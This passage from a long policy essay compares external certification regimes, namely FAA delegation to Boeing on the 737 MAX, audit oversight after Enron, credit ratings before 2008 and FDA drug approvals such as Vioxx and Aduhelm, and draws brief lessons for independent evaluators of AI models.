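Forkner was the only individual prosecutors charged over the approval. They accused him of learning in late 2016 how much MCAS's scope had expanded and hiding this from the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. Because so many people each knew part of the story, it was hard to prove that any one of them had committed a crime.

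No FAA official faced charges, and the agency is hard to sue because federal law protects many of its discretionary decisions. It answered mainly to Congress and the Inspector General, but the Senate Commerce Committee found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the Inspector General's review. The committee also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX return to service. The Inspector General made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the office's website still lists two as open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

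### What changed afterwards

Boeing had to redesign MCAS before the FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020. The safety issues the FAA (2022) reviewed included MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser. The new version compares both sensors, activates once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to override it.

Congress changed the certification system a month later with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the possible failures of any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individuals who act for it, and it may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The law also introduced penalties for managers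 who interfere with ODA staff.

These provisions closely fit the MAX record. A duty to disclose would have covered the redesign and the 10-second test, whatever Boeing called the software. Independence is harder to legislate because the representatives remain Boeing employees. The act set up an FAA expert panel to examine this. In its 2024 report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel concluded that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, since managers could still influence pay and the order of layoffs.

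The FAA also took back some of the work it had delegated. In November 2019 it decided to inspect every new MAX before delivery (Leeham News, *FAA assumes MAX inspections, won't slow deliveries, agency says*, 2019), and in 2022 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787 because of poor production quality. An airworthiness certificate concerns whether a particular aircraft is fit to leave the factory, but the MAX crashed because of its design, so this sanction did not apply to the function that had failed.

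Direct inspection did not catch everything either. In January 2024, a door-sized panel blew out of a MAX in flight. The FAA had by then been issuing the certificates for new MAX aircraft itself for more than four years, so government staff had cleared that plane. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes the cap on production that followed the blowout.

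The FAA returned the power in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks, which allowed a rough comparison of the two (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that production quality findings were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, and it gave the work back to Boeing in full on 20 July 2026. The result is encouraging, but Boeing knew about the comparison and had a strong reason to be careful. The result is also weak evidence of how the company's staff would judge a new design under schedule pressure.

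For the next version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, the agency took a larger part in the design work. The FAA (2026) reports that it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts, and approved the aircraft on 3 August 2026 after almost a decade of review. Some of that delay may have arisen because the agency is now more afraid of approving an unsafe aircraft. But the review also led to the redesign of an engine anti-ice system that could have overheated and weakened the surrounding structure, so the extra time was not all wasted.

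### Could the FAA do without delegation?

Supporters of delegation argue that no one outside the manufacturer has the knowledge or staff to check an airliner alone. The workload is large. Between 2013 and 2017, the FAA issued more than 4,000 supplemental type certificates, which cover modifications to existing aircraft, and over 10,000 parts approvals. Dan Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing everything in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

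The Special Committee defended the system of delegation as effective, citing a fall in the fatality rate on US airlines from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019. Flying became much safer while manufacturers' staff were making findings for the FAA, which is strong evidence against the idea that delegation usually ends in disaster. But the comparison makes the system look better than it should, because it starts in a year with several major crashes and excludes both MAX crashes, which happened in the 2019 financial year but on foreign airlines. Better training, technology and procedures also contributed to the improvement, so the fall in the rate doesn't show how delegation affected safety.

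The MAX case cannot settle that question either. Investigators studied it because the aircraft failed, and the many approvals that went well under the same system received no comparable scrutiny. The case therefore provides neither a failure rate for delegated certification nor a direct comparison with certification done entirely by the FAA. A single case can still disprove the claim that following the process guarantees a safe aircraft, and the MAX records are good enough to show how the approval went wrong.

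Those records only partly support the argument about expertise. Boeing's people knew more than the FAA. They ran the test, noticed the single sensor and worried about false readings. But the knowledge was scattered, and even the chief project engineer lacked important parts of it. The representatives who had it worked for a company that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars if the FAA asked for more training, and often no rule obliged them to pass it on. If all the work had been taken away from them, the FAA would have lost the people best placed to see the problem. It would have lost much less if they had been required to report the problem and protected when they did.

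A duty to report would matter for AI evaluators too. A developer's staff may have seen failures that an outsider would not think to look for. The developer can also change a model after the evaluator has tested it, as Boeing changed MCAS after its early safety analysis.

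## Finance: auditors after Enron and rating agencies after 2008

Boeing paid the employees who approved the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. Evaluators in finance are further removed from the companies they evaluate, because a company that sells shares or bonds hires an outside firm to check its accounts or rate its debt. These firms still failed badly twice within a decade. Accountants approved the books of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, and credit-rating agencies gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage securities that lost much of their market value in 2007 and 2008. Clients still pay both auditors and rating agencies. Congress put auditors under a powerful inspector after Enron, and after 2008 it tried to expose rating agencies to lawsuits over their published ratings, but that attempt stalled within a day.

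### What an audit opinion covers

An audit opinion is a short letter that accompanies a company's annual accounts. In the standard American form, the auditor states that the accounts present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under generally accepted accounting principles. An error is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. The auditor tests samples of transactions and claims only "reasonable assurance", meaning high confidence short of certainty. The auditor does not claim that the company is well run or that its shares are worth buying.

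This is a narrower claim than "safe", and auditors have a detailed rulebook to check the accounts against. They can also hold up a client by withholding approval, as Kraakman thought a gatekeeper must be able to do, because the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires audited accounts from companies that sell securities to the public.

### How Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts

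Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron's published accounts, did some of the company's internal auditing and sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. One of them wrote afterwards that the fees could conceivably reach $100 million a year.

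Much of the false accounting involved special purpose entities, separate companies that Enron set up to hold assets or debts. As *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) explains, accounting rules let Enron leave such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and had put in at least 3 per cent of its assets, with that money at risk throughout. An entity with $500 million of assets therefore needed only $15 million from an outsider. Some of Enron's entities failed even that test. Others promised to cover Enron's investment losses, but Enron was the only party with a substantial stake in those entities, so it was in effect insuring itself.

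When Enron corrected its accounts for 1997 to 2000, it cut its reported profits of about $2.7 billion by $508 million. Powers and colleagues believed that other transactions had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion more between mid-2000 and late 2001. They also found that Andersen had been extensively involved in structuring the deals and had billed $5.7 million, on top of its audit fee, for advice on two groups of them. Andersen's auditors were therefore checking transactions on which their own colleagues had advised.

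According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), the investigators concluded that Andersen had apparently failed in its professional responsibilities, and one of the firm's managing partners dismissed the investigation as "nothing more than a self-review". The complaint about independence was fair, since Enron's board had commissioned the report from three of its own members. They had also seen only some of Andersen's working papers. Andersen (2002) also argued that Enron officials alone had decided to create the partnerships. Its chief executive had told Congress that Enron made one entity look independent by hiding a side agreement. As in the Boeing case, the certifier had worked partly from false information.

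Andersen's own specialists had recognized some of the problems in Enron's accounting. The firm let Enron combine the results of several entities, hiding losses in some behind gains in others. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the firm's experts called this a "black-and-white" violation of accounting principles. Carl Bass, a member of the group that advised on difficult accounting questions, had challenged Enron's methods for years, until Andersen took him off the account at Enron's request.

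Enron's fees came to less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. In the earlier inequality, the firm's reputation (*R*) was worth vastly more than one client's business (*B*), so a firm acting as a single decision-maker would have refused to approve Enron's accounts. But the decision lay with David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron team, and losing the client would have hurt him far more than it hurt the firm. A large reputation therefore protects the public only if people in the firm who value it can overrule the partner who depends on the client. Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner who now chairs the American audit regulator, blames Andersen's failure on the partner's authority over the firm's technical experts. *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* (Ho, 2026) reports him as saying that the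 experts told the partner what the accounting should be and he ignored them.

### Why the firm collapsed

The government prosecuted Andersen for destroying documents, not for approving false accounts. By early October 2001 an Andersen lawyer had noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". On 10 October a senior partner urged 89 employees at a training meeting to follow the firm's document policy, adding that if papers were destroyed in the normal course and a lawsuit was filed the next day, "that's great". Over the following weeks, staff on the Enron team shredded papers and deleted files in bulk. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served a subpoena.

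Prosecutors charged Andersen in March 2002, and clients began to leave. The jury deadlocked after seven days and convicted the firm three days later. The criminal fine was only $500,000, but the SEC does not accept audits from convicted felons, so Andersen gave up its licences to practise on 31 August 2002.

In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful", and the justices held that the crime required awareness of wrongdoing. They did not find that Andersen had audited Enron properly or that the shredding was innocent. *Significant Meaninglessness*, an article in the Cato Institute's review of Supreme Court cases, points out that the jury's verdict seems to have rested on a lawyer's advice to Duncan to alter a draft memorandum, rather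 than on the shredding. By the time of the ruling, Andersen had about 200 employees, down from 28,000 in 2002.

Andersen's collapse showed other auditors that obstructing an investigation could destroy a firm, but they learned less from it about the penalty for a bad audit. Andersen had paid $7 million in June 2001 over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had overstated its profits. That was about what Enron paid it in fees every seven weeks.

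### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It attacked the conflict of interest from several directions:

- Auditors may no longer sell their audit clients a range of other services, including bookkeeping, internal auditing, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. They may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.
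- That committee, made up of independent directors, now hires and pays the auditor, a job that managers had often controlled.
- The lead partner on an audit must hand over to another partner after five years.
- A company must wait a year before it hires a member of its audit team into a top financial post.

Partner rotation is the weakest of these measures, since the new partner belongs to the same firm and inherits the client. Congress considered making companies change audit firms as well, but only ordered a study. Ernst & Young has audited Coca-Cola for about a century.

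The act's largest innovation was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee audits of public companies (PCAOB, 2025). Until then, the large audit firms had mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte's review of Andersen, published a month after Enron's bankruptcy, found Andersen's quality controls adequate.

The PCAOB registers audit firms and writes the standards they must meet. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors read the files of selected audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. If the auditor did not, the board can fine the firm, bar individuals or cancel the firm's registration. Companies and broker-dealers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm cannot punish a strict inspector by withdrawing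 funding.

In 2023 inspectors found that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence in 46 per cent of the audits inspected, and in 2024 the figure fell to 39 per cent. These figures do not estimate how many audits are bad overall, because inspectors choose risky audits to inspect, and accounts can be accurate even when the auditor lacks the evidence to know it. But almost none of these failures would have been discovered through a bankruptcy or a lawsuit, so inspection raises *p*, the chance of discovery in the earlier inequality.

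Audit firms prepare for inspections in advance. Logothetis, recalling his years at Ernst & Young, said that firms guess which audits the PCAOB may choose and "send an army of people" to review the papers. That is useful if the reviewers fix real problems. But the same incentive can lead to misconduct, as it did at KPMG, where some staff obtained confidential lists of forthcoming inspections through current and former PCAOB employees and used them to improve the files due for inspection. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle the matter, along with findings that its auditors had cheated in training exams.

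### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

Congress nearly abolished the board in 2025. On 22 May the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have transferred the board's duties to the SEC, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). In June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision needed 60 votes because it was not really about the budget. The ruling ended the attempt. The SEC had asked for up to $100 million to take over the work, according to Flook's *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate* (2025). That was a quarter of what the board was spending.

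On 22 July the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. Forman and Karageorge (2026) calculated in *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* that the board had imposed three-quarters of all the fines in its history under Williams. Even so, its fines on the whole profession totalled only $112 million over 21 years, a little more than two years of Enron's payments to Andersen.

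The board finished 37 cases in 2025, down from 51 the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall*. The drop within the year was steeper. Forman and Karageorge found that 31 of the 37 cases and 98 per cent of the fines came before Williams left. Politics does not explain all of the decline, because a long government shutdown also hampered regulators that autumn. The annual total was still well above the 2018 to 2021 average of 23.

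The SEC then cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362 million and the fee that supports it by 18.4 per cent, CFO Dive reported, while Atkins called the board's mission "crucial". The chair's salary fell by about half. Logothetis took over in February 2026. The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027 and plans to focus its investigations on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). That may be a sensible use of fewer staff, but it gives up part of what made the board valuable, because an auditor who signs without checking and happens to be right has less to fear.

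Some of the reorganisation is harder to judge. Cohn reported in August that the board would close the office that represented investors (*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). In November the board divided its enforcement staff into five specialist units, including one for the largest firms and one for audit failures with signs of fraud (Umesh, *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*, 2026).

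The board also faces a decision about the weakness that Logothetis sees in Andersen. A new standard, QC 1000, will govern the systems firms use to control the quality of their own audits. Hagy's *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000* (2026) reports that it is due to take effect on 15 December 2026, a year late. The original version required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate those systems. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that firms complained of the burden and that the board has proposed dropping this requirement.

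Logothetis also wants inspectors to concentrate more on a firm's systems and its riskiest clients. At a large firm, they now open about 55 audit files out of thousands. He prefers the FAA's approach of checking an airline's records and procedures rather than inspecting random planes at the gate. The comparison has some merit, because a sound system protects every client and 55 files are a small sample. But a review of procedures alone would probably have missed the 737 MAX's reliance on one sensor.

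The upheaval also exposes a weakness in the board's design. Auditors do not fund the board, but the SEC can remove its members at will. Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'* notes that Atkins is the third SEC chair in a row to remake the board. Daniel Goelzer, one of its founding members, said Congress had imagined a board of technical experts, and that replacing members became customary after the Supreme Court held that the SEC had this power (Ho (2026), in *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*). A certifier that expects its inspector to change course every four years may decide to wait for the next change.

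### How mortgage securities received top ratings

A credit rating is a forecast of how likely a borrower is to repay, and the top grade is AAA. Before 2008 the three large agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, rated securities that banks had built out of pools of thousands of home loans. The banks divided the income from each pool into layers. Losses fell on the bottom layer first and reached the top layer only after every layer below it had been wiped out.

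Layering can turn risky loans into a fairly safe security, but only if the loans fail independently. Suppose a pool holds two loans of $100, each with a 10 per cent chance of paying nothing, and the bank sells a senior claim to the first $100 that comes in. The senior holder loses only if both loans fail. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of that is 1 per cent. If the loans always fail together, it is 10 per cent, the same as for a single loan. The rating agencies' models relied heavily on years in which house prices had not fallen nationwide. When prices did fall nationwide, loans failed together. Banks had also gathered lower layers from many pools into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and the agencies had compounded the error by rating most of those AAA too.

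The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated AAA in 2006. A Senate subcommittee found that rating agencies had cut more than 90 per cent of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk, or speculative grade.

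A downgrade is only a revised forecast, though, and some downgrades were too pessimistic. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked what such securities paid. By the end of 2013, the AAA securities had lost 2.3 per cent on average, and the subprime AAA securities had done particularly well. This seriously challenges the usual account, but it does not exonerate the agencies. A loss of 2.3 per cent is large for the top grade, the study did not cover the CDOs, and holders who had to sell in 2008 could not wait for repayment.

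Messages inside the agencies showed that some staff had doubts at the time. In 2007, an S&P analyst complained that the model missed half of a deal's risk, then wrote that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Another employee hoped in 2006 to be "wealthy and retired" before the "house of cards" fell. Investigators picked these messages from millions of pages, so the messages do not establish how many analysts thought that way. A message from 2004 may be more informative. In it, an S&P employee reported losing a large deal because Moody's had demanded much less protection against losses. Bolton and colleagues later modelled this kind of shopping for ratings.

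The incentive had grown as Moody's came to rely more on structured securities, which brought in $199 million in 2000, a third of its revenue, and $887 million in 2006, or 44 per cent. Mathis and colleagues warned about this kind of shift towards complex products.

### The settlements

The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, and the company settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P signed a statement of facts acknowledging that business concerns had affected its decisions about updating its models, but it did not admit breaking the law. It also withdrew its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for S&P's downgrade of American government debt in 2011.

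In January 2017, Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million to settle with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than the one it had published, without telling the public, but it admitted no violation of law.

These were far larger than any penalty the PCAOB has imposed. But they came a decade or so after the ratings, when many of the people responsible had moved on. Moody's also paid slightly less than it had earned from structured securities in 2006 alone. Investors had sued too, and agencies fought those lawsuits partly by arguing that ratings were opinions protected as free speech.

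### The dispute over consent

American law makes a company liable for false statements in the documents it files when it offers securities to the public. An expert that agrees to let the company use its report in those documents is also liable, unless it can show that it investigated reasonably and believed the report. Auditors have accepted this liability since the 1930s. Rating agencies had an exemption, which the Dodd-Frank Act repealed in July 2010. After that, a company needed a rating agency's written consent to include the agency's rating in an offering document, and an agency that consented could face the same kind of lawsuits as an auditor.

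The agencies refused consent. SEC rules required issuers of securities backed by loans to disclose ratings in the document if the sale depended on them, so issuers could neither include the ratings without consent nor leave them out. Public sales of these securities began to stall. On 22 July, the day after President Obama signed the act, SEC staff told Ford's lending arm that they would not recommend action against it for leaving ratings out. The relief was meant to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely.

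Congress never restored the exemption, but the liability had little effect because it applied only to agencies that consented. The agencies kept selling ratings, and investors kept using them outside the document. The agencies could refuse consent because issuers had no alternative. They also had a reasonable argument that a 30-year forecast about mortgages is harder to defend in court than a statement about last year's accounts. AI evaluators would respond to similar liability in the same way if they could decline to be named in a developer's release documents while the developer still relied on their work.

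Dodd-Frank created an office within the SEC that must examine each registered rating agency every year. Its powers are narrower than those of the PCAOB, which writes auditing standards and judges auditors' work against them. An earlier law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so examiners can check whether an agency followed its own method but cannot make it adopt a better one.

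Congress also came close to changing who chooses the rating agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to rate new structured securities. Issuers would still have paid for ratings but could no longer have shopped for a favorable one. The final act replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC has not created such a board. Clients also still choose and pay their auditors, but unlike a rating agency, an auditor who favors a client has to consider that an outside inspector may review the audit file.

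### The fear of destroying another firm

Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large auditors from five to four. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, found that the remaining four audited 98 per cent of American public companies with revenue above $1 billion. A big company may have even fewer choices, because it cannot hire an auditor that already sells it services that auditors may not provide to companies they audit. Critics of harsh liability argue that regulators are now afraid to bring down another large firm, and that the firms know this.

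Some evidence suggests that authorities are more reluctant to shut down large audit firms than small ones. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors let it avoid a criminal trial in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. In 2024, by contrast, the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, a small firm that had faked audit work behind more than 1,500 filings. Regulators can close a small auditor with less disruption because its clients can go elsewhere.

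The objection is strongest against all-or-nothing penalties, like the one that put Andersen out of business. Regulators have also used lesser penalties. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from accepting new publicly traded audit clients for six months because it had a business relationship with a company it audited. In 2015 the SEC suspended S&P for a year from rating one kind of commercial mortgage security. Both firms lost business to rivals but survived. Very few outside organisations can test a frontier AI model, so a regulator whose only sanction was to close one of them would be in the same position as the prosecutors who spared KPMG.

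## Medicines and devices: approvals by the FDA and by European notified bodies

Only the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, can approve a new medicine for sale in the United States, so a drug company that dislikes its evaluator cannot hire another, as it could with an auditor or rating agency. But the FDA still depends on industry fees, and its officials face pressure from patients who want a drug now and from politicians who ask why a bad one was approved. Europe also has a public agency for many medicines, but it leaves certification of medical devices, such as breast implants, to firms that the manufacturer chooses and pays.

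### How the FDA approves a drug

The manufacturer runs the trials, starting with small ones to find a suitable dose and look for side effects, then larger ones to test whether the drug works. It then sends the data to the FDA, whose doctors, statisticians and chemists judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether the label is accurate and whether the factory can make the drug reliably. The agency may ask a committee of outside experts to vote on difficult questions, though it can overrule them.

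Companies pay for much of this work. Under a 1992 law, a manufacturer pays a fee with each application, which is about $4.7 million in the 2026 financial year if the application includes clinical data. Such fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. In return, the agency promises to meet deadlines, usually ten months for an ordinary review of a new drug and six for a priority review. A company pays whether or not its drug is approved, so the FDA loses no money by refusing a single application. The industry has more influence as a group, because it negotiates the terms with the FDA before Congress renews the fees every five years.

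A drug normally has to show a clinical benefit, meaning that patients feel better, function better or live longer. Since 1992 the FDA has also granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit. A shrinking tumour, for example, may predict longer survival and takes less time to observe. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), points out that neither the law nor the FDA defines that threshold. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial, often while patients are already taking the drug. The FDA's main drug centre approved 307 drugs this way between 1992 and 2023.

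### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999 after a priority review, mainly because it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, and the data showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes, according to the agency's Senate testimony (*Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, 2004). David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, told the same hearing that one trial before approval had found nearly seven times the risk of heart attack (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). Both statements could be true, since a large ratio in one trial may come from a handful of heart attacks.

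A much stronger warning came in November 2000. In a trial of 8,000 patients called VIGOR, those on a high dose of Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group to test this, but to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The FDA added the findings to the label in April 2002, but not under "Warnings", and Graham said the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

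Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial in people prone to colon polyps found more heart attacks and strokes among those taking the drug than among those taking a placebo. Six weeks earlier, according to Graham, FDA managers had seen no unresolved safety problem.

It remains uncertain how many people Vioxx harmed. An FDA memo based on Graham's research put the number of heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths at 27,785 between 1999 and 2003 (KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*). That research used California patient records to compare Vioxx with a rival drug, Celebrex. Graham told the Senate that 88,000 to 139,000 was more realistic, and that 30 to 40 per cent of those people had probably died. He calculated this range by applying the risks seen in Merck's own trials to Vioxx users across the country. Steven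 Galson, who ran the FDA's drug centre, called the estimates "junk science" (KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*). The weakness of Graham's range is that it assumes ordinary users faced the same risk as trial patients, who may have taken the drug for longer or at higher doses. Even the lower figure of 27,785 is about 80 times the number of people who died in the two 737 MAX crashes, though it includes heart attacks that people survived.

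Graham also said that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions and threatened to stop him presenting them at a conference. Kweder said colleagues had raised scientific questions and Graham had revised the conclusions voluntarily. According to a Washington Post story summarised in California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*, FDA managers made anonymous calls to a whistleblowers' group to discredit him. The agency gave him permission to publish in January 2005, and his study appeared in the Lancet the next month. Merck never brought Vioxx back, but an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that February that it could return to the market, so expert opinion was less settled than Graham's testimony suggests.

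Merck paid $4.85 billion in 2007 to settle about 50,000 lawsuits, Newser reported. In 2011 it agreed to pay another $950 million to the federal and state governments. As with Andersen, the criminal charge did not concern the central failure. Merck pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, while a civil settlement covered allegations that it had misled doctors and state health programmes about the heart risk (Justice Department's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*). The FDA paid nothing, and none of its officials faced charges.

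### Why approval comes with continuing duties

Trials before approval are too small to find rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that nobody will die of it in a trial of 5,000. Trials are also short, and they tend to exclude the frail patients who will later take the drug. Manufacturers must therefore keep reporting serious side effects to the FDA after approval, and the agency must decide whether to change the label, demand more research or withdraw the drug.

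Voluntary reports from doctors work best for unusual injuries. A heart attack in a 74-year-old with arthritis is not unusual, so the doctor may never suspect the painkiller. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) examined whether British medical records could have revealed the danger of Vioxx (rofecoxib) sooner. The researchers compared patients' use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier months. That method would have found a raised risk within two years of launch. A second method, which compared these patients with similar Vioxx users, would have taken three years. The researchers knew which drug and which harms to look for, whereas a regulator scanning thousands of drugs for any possible harm would also have had to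 deal with many false alarms.

Merck's own trials could have given an earlier warning. Its chief executive told the Senate that, until the final trial, the combined data had shown no extra risk compared with a placebo. Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled the company's placebo trials and found a 35 per cent higher risk of death or cardiovascular events in the data available by June 2001 (Medical Xpress, 2009). Litigation produced evidence as well as compensation, because six of the trials were unpublished and came to light only through lawsuits, according to MDedge.

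In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes after approval. Previously, the agency had often had to negotiate these. Congress also told it to build a system for searching health records. Graham had argued that the officials who approve a drug are badly placed to judge it later, because withdrawing it means admitting a mistake, and that the safety office could only try to persuade them. His criticism pointed to separating the two groups, but Congress did not do so, and they still work in the same FDA centre. A similar conflict could arise in AI if the evaluator that tested a model before release also investigated an accident involving it.

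### Aduhelm

Biogen designed Aduhelm to clear amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 the company stopped two large trials because an interim analysis suggested that the drug would not slow patients' decline. The final data showed a benefit in one trial and none in the other, although the two had the same design.

FDA staff worked with Biogen to make sense of a failed trial of its drug Aduhelm. After an 18-month investigation, staff of the Democratic-led House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce (2022), in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the two in a year. The true number is unknown because the FDA kept no clear record. Close contact can help a company design a better trial, but this trial had already failed, and the agency helping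 Biogen interpret it was also the one deciding whether to approve the drug. The FDA and Biogen jointly wrote a briefing document for the agency's outside advisers, although FDA statisticians disagreed with the favourable reading of the data.

In November 2020, ten of the 11 advisers voted against treating the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. An internal FDA council also responded unfavourably in April 2021. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, using the reduction in plaque as the surrogate, and approved Aduhelm on 7 June. It had never asked the advisers to vote on that route. Three of them resigned, and one called the decision "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

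The FDA's senior officials argued that patients had few alternatives and that, in the successful trial, those who lost more plaque seemed to do better. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, received accelerated approval in January 2023, and a confirmatory trial then verified its benefit. This makes the choice of plaque reduction as a surrogate look more reasonable than it did in 2021. It does not establish that Aduhelm helped anyone, and the FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to determine whether it did.

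Buyers eventually stopped Aduhelm. Biogen had hoped for as much as $18 billion a year from the drug and set a price of $56,000 per patient. Several large hospitals and insurers refused it, and sales for 2021 came to $3 million. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen's chief executive resigned, according to *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal* in Becker's Hospital Review. In 2024 the company stopped selling the drug and ended the confirmatory trial. A false approval does less damage if buyers judge the product for themselves, but few products have a buyer as large and well informed as Medicare.

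An internal FDA review found that the early contacts with Biogen were appropriate but that the joint document was a mistake. Billy Dunn, whose office led the work on Aduhelm, left the agency in 2023. The inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and found worrying departures from normal practice in three, including Aduhelm's. The investigators chose ten of the 24 because people they interviewed had already raised concerns, so three in 24 isn't a failure rate. They found no malfeasance or systemic flaw, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025).

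Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and by speeding up the procedure for withdrawing approval. Under the old procedure, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, another of the inspector general's three, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019 but stayed on the market until April 2023 because its maker contested the withdrawal.

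### Elevidys

The third approval that worried the inspector general was for eteplirsen, a drug from Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. In 2016 the FDA's reviewers concluded that eteplirsen raised levels of dystrophin, the muscle protein that patients lack, by too little to predict a benefit. The head of the drug centre overruled them, arguing partly that without approval Sarepta would lack the money to continue its research. Eight years later the confirmatory trial had still produced no evidence of benefit. Meanwhile the FDA had approved three similar drugs, and HHS OIG found that a reviewer who doubted one of them felt bound by the earlier decisions.

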